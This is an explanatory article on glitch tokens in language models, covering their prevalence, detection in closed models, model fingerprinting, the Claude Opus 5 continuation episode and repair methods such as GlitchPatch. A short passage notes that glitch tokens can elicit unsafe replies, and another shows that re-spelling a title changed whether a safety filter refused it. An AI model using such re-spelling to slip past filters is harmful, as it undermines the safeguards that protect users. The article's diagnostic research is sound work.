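Dropping both character tasks only partly closes the gap. With repetition as the only test, Mistral still has 3,058 glitch tokens, 58 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed, and Llama 3.1 8B has 11,733, 21 times as many. Some of these are probably strings that are hard to copy exactly. Tang and colleagues require a byte-for-byte match, and vocabularies contain many runs of spaces, rows of brackets and pieces of code with their own quotation marks. In Li and colleagues' set, 46% of Llama 2 7B's glitch tokens contained a character outside the basic English character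 set, such as the "é" in "réalis", and 48% of GPT-4's consisted entirely of symbols.

The right count depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to know which vocabulary entries were wasted needs something close to Land and Bartolo's test. Someone whose program must copy product codes without errors needs a count of every token that the model fails to repeat when simply asked to, whatever the cause.

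### Counts for 2026 models

Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of six recent open models. The percentages in the table are shares of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 17,377 (7.0%) | 24,565 (9.9%) | 31,040 (12.5%) |
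| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 18,444 (7.4%) | 27,144 (10.9%) | 35,261 (14.2%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 (8.3%) | 29,560 (11.3%) | 36,045 (13.8%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 23,464 (9.0%) | 35,152 (13.4%) | 48,287 (18.4%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 (7.9%) | 17,026 (11.0%) | 20,444 (13.2%) |

These shares are not much lower than those of older models. By the repetition test alone, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) fails on 9.1% of its vocabulary and the 70B version on 7.8%. Newer vocabularies tend to be larger, so the number of glitch tokens has mostly gone up.

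The number of severely under-trained tokens in these models is probably much smaller. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained, which for Qwen3.8-27B would mean roughly 250 to 2,500 tokens. This is only a rough guide, because the range comes from models released by 2024 and some of them fell outside it, including Qwen1.5 32B at 1.6%.

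## How can a glitch token be recognised in a closed model?

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's embeddings, but they can often find glitch tokens using its tokenizer (if the developer has published it), open models with the same vocabulary, and prompts. A strange reply alone doesn't prove that a token caused it. The best evidence is a string that the model misreads as a single token but reads correctly when split into several. The odd replies that Claude Opus 5 gave in July 2026 don't fit this pattern, although Tang and colleagues cite them as a case of glitch tokens.

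### Candidates from related models

Land and Bartolo tested closed models by putting suspicious strings into a Python list called "passwords". They asked the model to move each entry to its own line and never to change a value, however strange it looked. Models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens, so the researchers put a label such as "Mistral:" before some of the strings.

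| Model | Source of the suspicious strings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's "medium" model | under-trained tokens of Llama 2 | could not repeat them |
| Mistral's "large" model | under-trained tokens of Mistral's open models | failed on typical ones |
| Claude 2.1 | fragments in the published Claude 2 tokenizer | failed on some |
| Claude 3 models | the same fragments | no failures |
| OpenAI models before GPT-4o | under-trained tokens of open models that use GPT-4's vocabulary | failed on many |
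| GPT-4o | GPT-4o's published tokenizer | failed on some |

An early version of Mistral's "medium" model had leaked, and the leak suggested that Mistral had built it from Llama 2 70B. The failures support this, because a model with a different vocabulary would probably have split the strings into ordinary pieces. But a new model trained on similar text with Llama 2's vocabulary could fail in much the same way. The "large" model sometimes answered with special tokens, including one for tool calls, which later appeared in the published tokenizer of another Mistral model.

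Land and Bartolo had no open model related to Claude 2.1 to take candidates from, so they searched the Claude 2 tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "BFrontend" in "DVBFrontend". Such tokens are likely to be intermediate fragments. None of these strings caused errors in the Claude 3 models. This alone is weak evidence of a new tokenizer, since Anthropic could have kept the vocabulary and trained on text containing the strings. However, according to Anthropic's software notes, the Claude 2 tokenizer is not accurate for Claude 3.

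OpenAI's older models failed on strings including "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative". They either gave a wrong string and then could not tell it apart from the original, or started repeating themselves. In GPT-4o, one character seemed to end the reply, and some of the Chinese advertising tokens caused errors.

This password test can produce false alarms. Land and Bartolo note that a model with a strong preference for English may consistently translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. The model then fails the test even though it has processed the token correctly.

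Another approach tests the vocabulary without related models. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) looked for tokens that make a model unsure of its next word, using only OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model. The search found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and cost $24.39. Like GlitchMiner, this method will tend to miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence.

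### The same wrong word in related models

Related models often make similar mistakes, so a glitch token can help identify the base model behind a closed one. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, the pseudonymous researcher janus asked several of OpenAI's instruction-trained models to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted the token each one favoured in its answer. janus then looked up the probability that each base model gave this token after the same prompt. An unusually high probability suggested that the instruction-trained model came from that base model.

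The next table shows the two base models with the highest probabilities in each case. The last column is calculated from the unrounded figures in the post.

| Instruction-trained model | Favoured token | Highest base model | Second-highest base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% | 2.5 |
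| text-curie-001 | "Go" | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 390 |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% | 1.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.037% | 860 |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.057% | 580 |

janus found a match for every model except text-davinci-001 and davinci-instruct-beta. The matches for curie and code-davinci-002 are convincing, but those for ada and babbage are not. Babbage leads by a factor of 2.5 for text-babbage-001, which janus counted as a match, and by the same factor for text-davinci-001, which janus did not. One commenter asked for error rates on models whose origins are known, which the post does not give.

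Comparing only the models' written answers would have been less reliable. The models text-davinci-002 ("disperse") and text-davinci-003 ("distribute") share a base model, but text-davinci-002 gave "dist" a probability of 0.0000004%, so its answers would almost never have revealed the connection. The full method requires access to the base models' probabilities, and companies usually do not release the base models of their leading systems.

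janus suspected that the substitutes depend on the random starting values of the embeddings. The matches don't test this idea, because an instruction-trained model starts from the finished weights of its base model. It would inherit the base model's reading of a token whatever had caused that reading.

The post presents the experiment as a step towards a safety check. Its co-author JDP had proposed that replies to unfamiliar inputs might reveal which general strategy a model has learned, so that developers could stop a dangerous training run early. A commenter objected that the glitch-token fingerprint may reflect meaningless differences in starting values, which a useful safety check would have to ignore.

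Models can be told apart by their outputs without glitch tokens, even when they were trained on exactly the same dataset (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025, *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*). Different answers to a glitch token are therefore not good evidence that two models had different training data.

### What gpt-oss suggests about OpenAI's training data

In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, their tokenizer adds chat-formatting tokens to the vocabulary used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports that GPT-5 uses this vocabulary too. Researchers can therefore look for unusual tokens in the gpt-oss weights and test them on the closed GPT-5.

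When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population", the model output a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". If the translations are right, GPT-5 may have learned roughly what the token means without learning to write it.

About 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very small embeddings, with norms around 2. Most are reserved special tokens, and Finke concludes that they probably never occurred in training and shrank through weight decay. But the Chinese tokens for gambling and pornography have some of the largest embeddings, with norms around 200, not far below those of "The" (233) and " code" (244).

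Finke then asked three versions of GPT-5 and two gpt-oss models to translate the Chinese tokens with the largest norms and name their language, four times per token. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of the 49 tokens listed and never right for 19. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly.

Finke calls this "strong evidence" that the models saw phrases from adult websites in training. That seems reasonable, because a model never sees the characters in a token and so can't work out its meaning from them. But the phrases may have come from elsewhere. Finke found many of them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in spam and in lists of phrases for moderators to block. Tokens with more search results on GitHub also tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448), which Finke calls "weak evidence" that OpenAI used text from GitHub. The correlation could also arise because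 phrases that are common on GitHub are common across the whole web.

The post also suggests that tokens the models did not recognise were probably absent from the training data, but the norms contradict this. For example, all five models failed every time on "彩娱乐彩票", a lottery phrase, but its norm in gpt-oss is about 208, when it should be closer to 2 if the token had never occurred in training. It may have appeared only in blocks of spam, which contain little information about its meaning.

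A commenter on the post objected that many factors affect the norm of an embedding, and that Finke's reading of the small norms assumes untied embeddings and a particular form of weight decay. Nobody has explained the large norms either, though Adam's enlarged steps for rare tokens are one possible cause. The norms describe only gpt-oss, and all the evidence about GPT-5 comes from its answers.

### Claude Opus 5 and the unfinished message

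On 27 July 2026, users of the social network X began sharing strange replies from Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5. Some had sent it text with a divider made of spaced hyphens, "- - -". Two days later, another post popularized the prompt "see the below —". The model sometimes produced a story, a mathematical proof or a whole conversation instead of a question about what was missing.

Hruss (2026) proposed in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* that the model treated the message as unfinished and continued it, as a base model would. When Hruss asked why it had written a reply, the model consistently answered that the text had come from the user. This fits the explanation, though a model's account of its own output is weak evidence. The content also followed the request. For example, "see the math proof below" led to a proof.

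Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, describes several hundred such replies. The first attempt got an ordinary answer that nothing had arrived, but the second produced a biography of Nicholls's late father. Some users thought they were seeing other people's private messages, but Nicholls considers this very unlikely because the replies used phrases typical of Claude and drew on details the model had saved about Nicholls.

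The most systematic test is in a blog post, *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026). It covers 649 requests through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own API. In one part of the test, the whole message was a punctuation mark or a short string, with no other instructions.

| Message | Average reply in tokens | Strange replies? |
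|---|---|---|
| Two number signs | 1,849 | yes |
| A long row of hyphens | 1,399 | yes |
| Three hyphens | 1,326 | yes |
| Three underscores | 666 | yes |
| Three equals signs | 464 | yes |
| Three asterisks | 254 | yes |
| An HTML tag for a dividing line, and several other marks | 84–223 | no |
| Two hyphens | 96 | no |
| One hyphen | 91 | no |
| "hi" | 34 | no |

The blog attributes the pattern to Markdown, a system for formatting text in which number signs mark a heading and three hyphens draw a line. Two hyphens have no such function. But the rule is not exact, since ">" and "1." didn't trigger the effect even though they begin a quotation and a numbered list in Markdown. The averages are also rough, because this part of the test used only 72 requests across all the strings, and replies to ten identical messages of three hyphens ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

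Another test shows more directly that the model was continuing the user's text. The message was the start of a web page file and ended in "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id", "_title" or "_categories", which turned the last word into "post_id", "post_title" or "post_categories". By contrast, when an ordinary sentence broke off at "The quick brown fo", in all 12 trials the model pointed out that the message seemed incomplete.

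The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation, made a large difference. Without one, three hyphens sent through Anthropic's API led to an invented document in 7 to 10 of 12 replies. With a one-line system prompt saying that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, this happened in 0 of 24 replies. If the true rate had still been 7 in 12, the chance of seeing none in 24 would have been less than one in a billion. With the shorter prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", 9 of 12 replies were still invented documents.

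The study has obvious weaknesses. Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis, while the blog's author mostly directed the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, reviewed the statistics, which led to the withdrawal of two findings. However, the raw replies are public, and other people also found the main effect in their own tests.

This evidence does not support a glitch token. Number signs, hyphens and the words "see the below" are common in text, so their tokens are very unlikely to be under-trained. Several different strings had the same effect, and a sentence about the conversation stopped the effect even though the three hyphens were unchanged. The model also evidently read the word "post" correctly, since it extended it. A better explanation is an unusual combination of common tokens, perhaps a divider at the very end of a message with little around it to show that this is a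 conversation.

Hruss's post, which Tang and colleagues cite, reports no token that Opus 5 failed to repeat, spell or count. Tang and colleagues experimented only on open models, so their results add no evidence about Opus 5. Their citation of Finke for GPT-5 is better supported, because Finke tested individual vocabulary entries.

### A model stuck in a loop

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum titled "ChatGPT 6 (High) infinite token repetition loop". Glitch tokens can cause loops, as Land and Bartolo saw in older OpenAI models, but other things can too. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "are" about a thousand times during a long task, and someone replied on the forum that this is a known issue. Because "are" is one of the most common words in English, a lack of training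 can't be the reason.

Another user describes similar loops in gpt-oss-120b in *Model endless repeating the same statement*. The loops occurred with three different hosting companies, so a fault at one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

A token that appears repeatedly in a reply may also be unrelated to what started the loop. To attribute the GPT-6 loop to a glitch token, someone would have to identify a token in the input that triggers it and show that the loop stops when the same text is split into different tokens. The report's title does not mention such a token, so the citation does not establish that GPT-6 has a glitch token.

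### Separating the causes

A few controls can usually distinguish a glitch token from the other causes:

1. **Split the string differently.** Add or remove a space, or insert a hyphen, and use the tokenizer to check that the pieces have really changed. In Willison's example, GPT-4 misread " davidjl". If it can repeat "david-jl", the letters themselves are not the problem.
2. **Try a neighbouring token.** Choose a similar string that the model has probably seen more often. For GPT-5's Abkhaz error, this could be a more common Abkhaz word. If GPT-5 also answers that one in Malayalam, it may simply be bad at Abkhaz.
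3. **Keep the string and change everything else.** Put it in a list, a sentence and a piece of code, with and without a system prompt. A glitch token should cause trouble in most of these settings, while the Opus 5 effect largely depended on the setting.
4. **Repeat the same request.** If a failure occurs in 10% of replies, ten trials will miss it 35% of the time.
5. **Ask a model with another tokenizer.** If it handles the string well, the text is not too obscure for language models in general. But the other model may also just know more about the subject. The best comparison is a related model with a different vocabulary, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o.

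Re-spelling alone can mislead, because safety filters may also react to an exact string. In tests by Austin's Nerdy Things, Anthropic's API refused the unfinished title "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" in all 12 trials. It refused none when the tester either removed the number or replaced "Cartographer" with "Blacksmith". The API marked the replies as refusals and the title consists of ordinary words, which suggests a filter rather than a glitch token, although the behaviour looks similar.

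Failed replications also need careful interpretation. One reader of Hruss's post got the strange replies about 70% of the time, while another failed more than 30 times in Anthropic's app and then succeeded through the API. Bad luck can't explain this difference, so the setup must have mattered. A system prompt may be the cause, but Nicholls did get the effect in the app.

The provider can also change a closed model or its settings without notice. Nicholls could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5 after 2 August and suspects that Anthropic had partly fixed it, though Anthropic had not commented publicly. Rumbelow and Watkins had the same problem with ChatGPT in 2023. A useful report of a glitch token therefore gives the date, the exact model version, the full prompt and the number of trials.

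## What harm do glitch tokens do, and can they be repaired?

Glitch tokens hardly affect a model's scores on standard benchmarks, because few questions contain one and even fewer depend on it. But models often fail tasks that do depend on a glitch token. In tests by Tang and colleagues, five models averaged 45.2% accuracy on such tasks. Their repair method, GlitchPatch, raised this to 67.8% without changing the models, by replacing each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text.

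### How often glitch tokens occur

Li and colleagues measured how often the glitch tokens of seven models appear in the Alpaca instruction examples and in two versions of ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. On average, glitch tokens made up 3.4% of the tokens in Alpaca and 2.1% and 2.2% of those in the two ShareGPT versions. For individual models, the share ranged from 0.9% to 6.7%.

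These percentages include many common strings because they are based on the broad three-task definition of a glitch token. Tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp" must be far less frequent in such text.

Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens much less often, although they used the same three tasks and classed 12% to 20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Only 1.9% of the questions in four benchmarks contained one. The share was 0.6% for school mathematics problems and 7.6% for programming tasks. If 2% of tokens were glitch tokens, scattered at random, 87% of 100-token questions would contain at least one. The two studies examined mostly different models, and chat logs probably contain more code and unusual formatting than exam questions, but neither paper explains such a large gap.

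Even when a benchmark question contained a glitch token, the answer rarely depended on it. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 questions across ten models. This turned five wrong answers into right ones and two right answers into wrong ones, and made no difference to the other 482.

### What goes wrong

Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. With a space between "The" and "Nitrome", the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered correctly. Without the space, the tokenizer produced the glitch token " TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. Very large models make similar errors. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, to repeat "ennettuna", and it answered "abcabcabcabc".

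When Llama 2 7B failed to repeat a token, 27% of its answers were near misses with a spelling mistake, 16% were unrelated words, 27% repeated part of the request or asked for the string again, and 30% were random characters. A near miss in a product code or file name may do the most harm, because it looks right. Glitch tokens also led to longer replies, averaging 199 tokens compared with 59 for normal tokens, which makes the model more expensive to run.

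To measure the damage in more realistic tasks, Tang and colleagues drew 2,000 glitch tokens at random for each of five models.

| Task | Correct if | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | the answer is relevant, according to GPT-5.6-Terra | 43.7% |
| Copy a sentence that contains the token | the copy is exact, apart from spacing | 39.5% |
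| Complete a function that uses the token as a name | the code uses the name correctly | 52.6% |

About 71% of the tokens caused a failure in at least one task. The figure was only slightly lower, at 67%, for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The experiment did not include normal tokens, so some of these failures may have other causes. For example, a question about an obscure software library is hard however the tokenizer splits its name. The improvement from GlitchPatch is better evidence of the damage, because the text and the tasks stayed the same. It suggests that glitch tokens account for at least 22.6 percentage points of the error rate.

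Glitch tokens can also lead a model to produce unsafe replies. Tang and colleagues found that repairing the tokens makes such replies much less common.

### Repairs inside the model

A better tokenizer doesn't help a model that is already trained. One possible repair is to train the model further on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B, using 3,000 examples of repetition requests, and compared it with their own method, GlitchProber.

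| Test | Original model | With GlitchProber | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 31.5% | 30.1% | 23.8% |
| Programming, one attempt (HumanEval) | 12.9% | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 45.3% | 41.7% | 22.9% |

Further training on glitch tokens almost eliminated one model's ability to program. The damage probably depends on the training method, because Fan and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on glitch tokens, and its MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 42.3%.

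**GlitchProber** changes activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. It first records the activations of a sample of normal tokens in the small neural networks of some later layers. It then finds the activations that are above 1 for more than 99% of normal tokens, and those that don't exceed 1 for any of them. When the prompt contains a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a constant β to the first group and divides the second group by a constant α.

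Suppose β is 1.5 and α is 4. If a number is usually about 2.5 but only 0.7 for a glitch token, adding β raises it to 2.2. If another number should stay below 1 but reaches 3.2, dividing it by α lowers it to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues used these values of β and α in a simplified version, which repaired 36.8% of glitch tokens on average. Calculating the constants separately for each model raised this to 50.1%. The researchers left attention unchanged because altering it could disrupt the connections between tokens.

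**GlitchEdit**, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes a glitch token's row in the embedding table and needs no training. In their later comparison, it mixed the row with the rows of 1 to 10 normal neighbours, tried different proportions, and kept a new row only if the model's behaviour improved. For example, mixing a glitch token at (0.2, 0.2) equally with neighbours that average (4, 3) gives (2.1, 1.6). The neighbours stand for other strings, so it is not obvious why this should help a model spell the token. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the token's score as a possible next token.

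**GlitchCleaner** adds a small trainable correction to certain weight matrices in the later layers. If *W* is one of these matrices, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + λ (α/*r*) *AB*

where *A* and *B* are two narrow matrices and *r* is the number of columns in *A* and rows in *B*. Fan and colleagues set both *r* and the scaling factor α to 4. For a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers, *A* and *B* together have about 60,000 numbers, compared with 45 million in *W*. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model processes all other prompts exactly as before.

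Fan and colleagues trained *A* and *B* on the correct answers and reported an average repair rate of 86.9% on five models. This figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the training examples contained the same tokens and the same prompt wording as the test. They also call the method lossless, but that is guaranteed only when λ is 0. Gemma 2B's mathematics score fell from 11.0% to 9.3%, perhaps because they had classed 12% of its vocabulary as glitch tokens, so many ordinary questions could trigger the correction.

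### Why deleting merge rules backfires

All three methods require access to the model's internals. Many companies would rather leave a tested model unchanged, so Tang and colleagues looked for a repair that changes only the model's input. They first deleted the BPE merge rule that produces each glitch token, so that the tokenizer would stop one step earlier and leave two shorter pieces.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
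|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.8% (about 8,100) | 40.7% (about 12,000) |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.7% (about 10,300) | 6.5% (about 14,200) |
| Glitch tokens before, as a share of the vocabulary | 17.2% | 11.9% |
| Glitch tokens after | 18.9% | 12.7% |

Both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before because many glitch tokens are also intermediate pieces that the tokenizer uses to build longer, normal tokens, as "rastructure" is for "Infrastructure".

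Undoing more merges did not solve the problem. Going back one, two or three steps fixed 36.8%, 33.1% and 37.8% of glitch tokens in Llama, and 40.7%, 44.2% and 38.6% in Qwen. The number of broken normal tokens rose with every step in both models.

### A tested replacement for each token

After the tokenizer has processed a prompt, GlitchPatch looks up each token number in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any it finds. It does not change the tokenizer or its merge rules. "Infrastructure" remains a single token because its number is not in the table.

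Building the table takes four steps for each glitch token:

1. **Find the alternatives.** List the sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text with at most eight extra tokens. They can include tokens that BPE would never have used for this string.
2. **Rank them.** Estimate how often the model fails on each piece and each pair of neighbouring pieces, and keep the eight most promising sequences.
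3. **Test them in full prompts.** Reject any sequence that fails one of three basic tests. Try the others on twelve further prompts about repeating, spelling and counting, and choose the one with the highest utility.
4. **Confirm the choice.** Test it on four new prompts, and keep the original token if it fails any of them.

The utility of replacing glitch token *g* with sequence *p* is

*U*(*g*, *p*) = *N*_fix/*m* − κ *N*_reg/*m*₊ − λ Δ/*B*

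Here *m* is the number of test prompts, 12, and *m*₊ is the number the model passes with the original token. *N*_fix is the number of failures the replacement fixes, and *N*_reg is the number of successes it breaks. Δ is the number of extra tokens, and *B* is its maximum, 8. Tang and colleagues set κ to 2, so that breaking a success lowers the utility at least twice as much as fixing a failure raises it. They set λ to 0.02 and accept a replacement only if its utility is above 0.05.

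The next table applies the formula to "rastructure" with invented pieces and test results. Suppose the model passes 5 of the 12 prompts with the original token.

| Replacement | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Extra tokens | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ra", "structure" | 6 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 6/12 − 0 − 0.0025 ≈ 0.50 |
| "r", "ast", "ructure" | 7 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 2 | 7/12 − 2/5 − 0.005 ≈ 0.18 |
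| eleven single letters | not tested | not tested | 10 | over the limit |

GlitchPatch would select the first replacement, although the second fixes more failures. The penalty for extra tokens mostly breaks ties, since even eight extra tokens lower the utility by only 0.02, while one fixed failure raises it by 0.083.

The formula doesn't work for a token that fails all twelve prompts, because *m*₊ is then zero. GlitchPatch leaves these tokens unchanged, so it does not repair the worst cases. This affects only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, perhaps because some of the prompts, such as those about whether a length is within a given range, are easy to pass by chance.

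### Ten models, four methods

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on ten models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. They counted a glitch token as fixed only if the model then passed all three tasks. The last column shows average accuracy on the question, copying and programming tasks for five of the models.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all models | Preparation per model | Accuracy on the three tasks |
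|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | embedding rows | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | added weights | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | input tokens | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | 67.8% |

GlitchPatch fixed the most glitch tokens in every model, from 80.5% in Gemma 4 E4B to 91.0% in Llama 3.1 70B. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.9% to 2.3%. The prediction loss on the 32 tokens of ordinary text after a glitch token also fell by 3.8%.

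The zero for broken normal tokens is a result of the design more than an experimental finding, because the model receives exactly the same input as before if a prompt contains no token from the table. This advantage is small in practice, since the other methods broke fewer than 0.05% of about 1.6 million normal tokens. The zero also doesn't cover normal words next to a replaced glitch token, which Tang and colleagues tested separately with 1,500 questions about the surrounding text. Six answers changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, so any side effect is small.

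The comparison is not independent, because Tang and colleagues developed both GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit and adapted the other two methods to the new models. GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did worse than in their developers' own tests, where they repaired 50.1% and 86.9% respectively. The stricter definition of a repair does not explain GlitchProber's result, because its average was only 22.9% on repetition alone. The newer models or Tang and colleagues' adaptation of the method might explain it. Implementation also affects speed. GlitchProber made replies about 9% slower in this comparison, but a simple version by Fan and colleagues cut Llama 2's output from 66 tokens per second to 12.

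GlitchPatch may also benefit from choosing its replacements using the same kinds of task as the final test, although the wording differs. On the question and programming tasks, which are a fairer comparison in this respect, the four methods ranked in the same order, but GlitchPatch's lead over GlitchCleaner was smaller. Tang and colleagues chose GlitchPatch's settings using only Qwen3.8-27B, and it worked about as well on the other models, so the settings do not seem to depend heavily on that model.

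In Qwen3.8-27B, 5.0% of glitch tokens, such as single bytes, had no usable replacement. Another 7.5% had at least one but remained unrepaired, usually because no replacement improved the results enough. The fix rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three replacements and 98.7% for those with more than 50.

GlitchPatch is mainly useful to the model's operator. Someone who can only send text to a closed model can't control the token numbers and has to add a space or hyphen instead, which changes the text. The operator has to rebuild the table after any change to the model's weights, because the best replacements may change. Rebuilding it took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight A100 processors.

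### Where the fault lies

GlitchPatch changes only the vectors that enter the first layer, leaving the text, the request and the model's weights the same. When it succeeds, the model must therefore already be able to process the string and write it in a reply. The fault lies in the single token's vector or in how the layers respond to it, not in a lack of knowledge about the string. The earlier finding that GPT-4 Turbo could repeat Chinese strings on which GPT-4o failed supports the same conclusion, but it came from comparing two different models.

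Shorter pieces could also make spelling and counting easier even when nothing is wrong with the original token. This cannot explain most of the repairs, because GlitchPatch still fixed 82.2% on average when the only test was repetition. Accuracy on questions about named things also rose, from 43.7% to 69.3%, and those questions required no spelling or counting.

Splitting a glitch token into pieces avoids its faulty vector, but how often this fixes the token depends on which pieces are used. In three of the models, replacing each glitch token with the two pieces from its last merge fixed 38% to 44% of them. Splitting it completely into characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even with no limit on length. GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% in the same models. The best pieces often come from outside the token's own merge history. When Tang and colleagues restricted the search to that history, the fix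 rate for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 73.8%.

GlitchEdit, a repair inside the model, changes little besides a token's embedding row, yet it fixed more than half of the glitch tokens. In those cases, the existing layers produced the right answer once they received a better vector.

GlitchCleaner leaves each token's embedding row as it is and corrects only later layers, 19 to 28 in Llama 2. With one shared correction, the model learned to repeat 4,210 of 4,743 glitch tokens. If the tokens had all led to the same internal state by layer 19, the corrected model would have written the same string for all of them. Information about which token the user typed had evidently survived to that layer, although the original model did not use it correctly.

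None of this shows that the output embeddings of glitch tokens work properly, because the tests check only the text of the reply, which the model may have spelled with ordinary tokens. GlitchPatch replaces tokens only in the input, so the model may still be unable to produce a token that it could not produce before.

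## How far can a model be interpreted token by token?

Researchers often describe a vector inside a model by listing the tokens that match it best. This works well when the vector stands for a common word. When it stands for something else, such as one of the many words that have no token of their own, the method still produces a list, and under-trained tokens can rank at the top without any connection in meaning. Similar caution applies to GPT-3's replies about the glitch tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan", because much of their apparent meaning depended on the wording of the prompts.

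### The logit lens

A model normally compares only its final vector with the output embeddings. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) made the same comparison at earlier layers of GPT-2. This method, called the *logit lens*, takes the vector after a middle layer, applies the final normalization and computes a logit for every token. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a middle-layer vector may already resemble the final one.

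Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains a token "xqz" that never occurs in the training text, and that training has pushed its output embedding to (−3, −3). The next table shows the lens applied to three invented vectors, without normalization.

| Vector | " apples" (4, 3) | " bones" (3, 4) | "xqz" (−3, −3) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer: (−1, −1) | −7 | −7 | 6 | "xqz" |
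| After the second layer: (1, 2) | 10 | 11 | −9 | " bones" |
| Final vector: (2, 1) | 11 | 10 | −9 | " apples" |

The last two rows show the kind of result a user of the lens hopes for, as the model's prediction shifts from " bones" to " apples". The first row is an artefact, because the unused token scores low only for vectors with mostly positive numbers, like the final one, and the vector after the first layer doesn't have mostly positive numbers.

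The same error could occur in real models. Land and Bartolo suggest that final vectors contain a constant component that gives unused tokens very low logits. If an earlier vector lacks this component or has it reversed, those logits would no longer be suppressed, and many would rise together because the output embeddings of unused tokens share a direction. If the top tokens then included "quickShip", "catentry" and "soDeliveryDate", the vector might seem to represent online shopping. This is an inference from how training works.

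GPT-Neo is the closest documented case. The lens works fairly well on GPT-2, but on GPT-Neo it produces extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. In an online discussion, Arora notes that a large constant offset in all the embeddings explains their high cosine similarity, and that the later layers have to account for it. Adding the same offset to every output embedding would not change the ranking of tokens. But GPT-Neo has tied embeddings, so the vectors that enter its layers also contain the offset, which raises some tokens' logits more than others'. That could explain the strange readouts, although the unlikely tokens are not necessarily under-trained.

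The *tuned lens*, a trained variant that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first corrects the vector *h* with a map learned separately for each layer:

*h*′ = *A* *h* + *b*

*A* and *b* are trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If *A* changes nothing and *b* is (3, 2), the first vector in the table becomes (2, 1), and the top token changes from "xqz" to " apples". The artefact is gone, but " apples" now comes from *b*, which is the same for every text. The tuned lens should also rarely list an unused token, even when the vector encodes one, because the model's final predictions almost never include it. Both risks are inferred from the method's design and are not reported failures.

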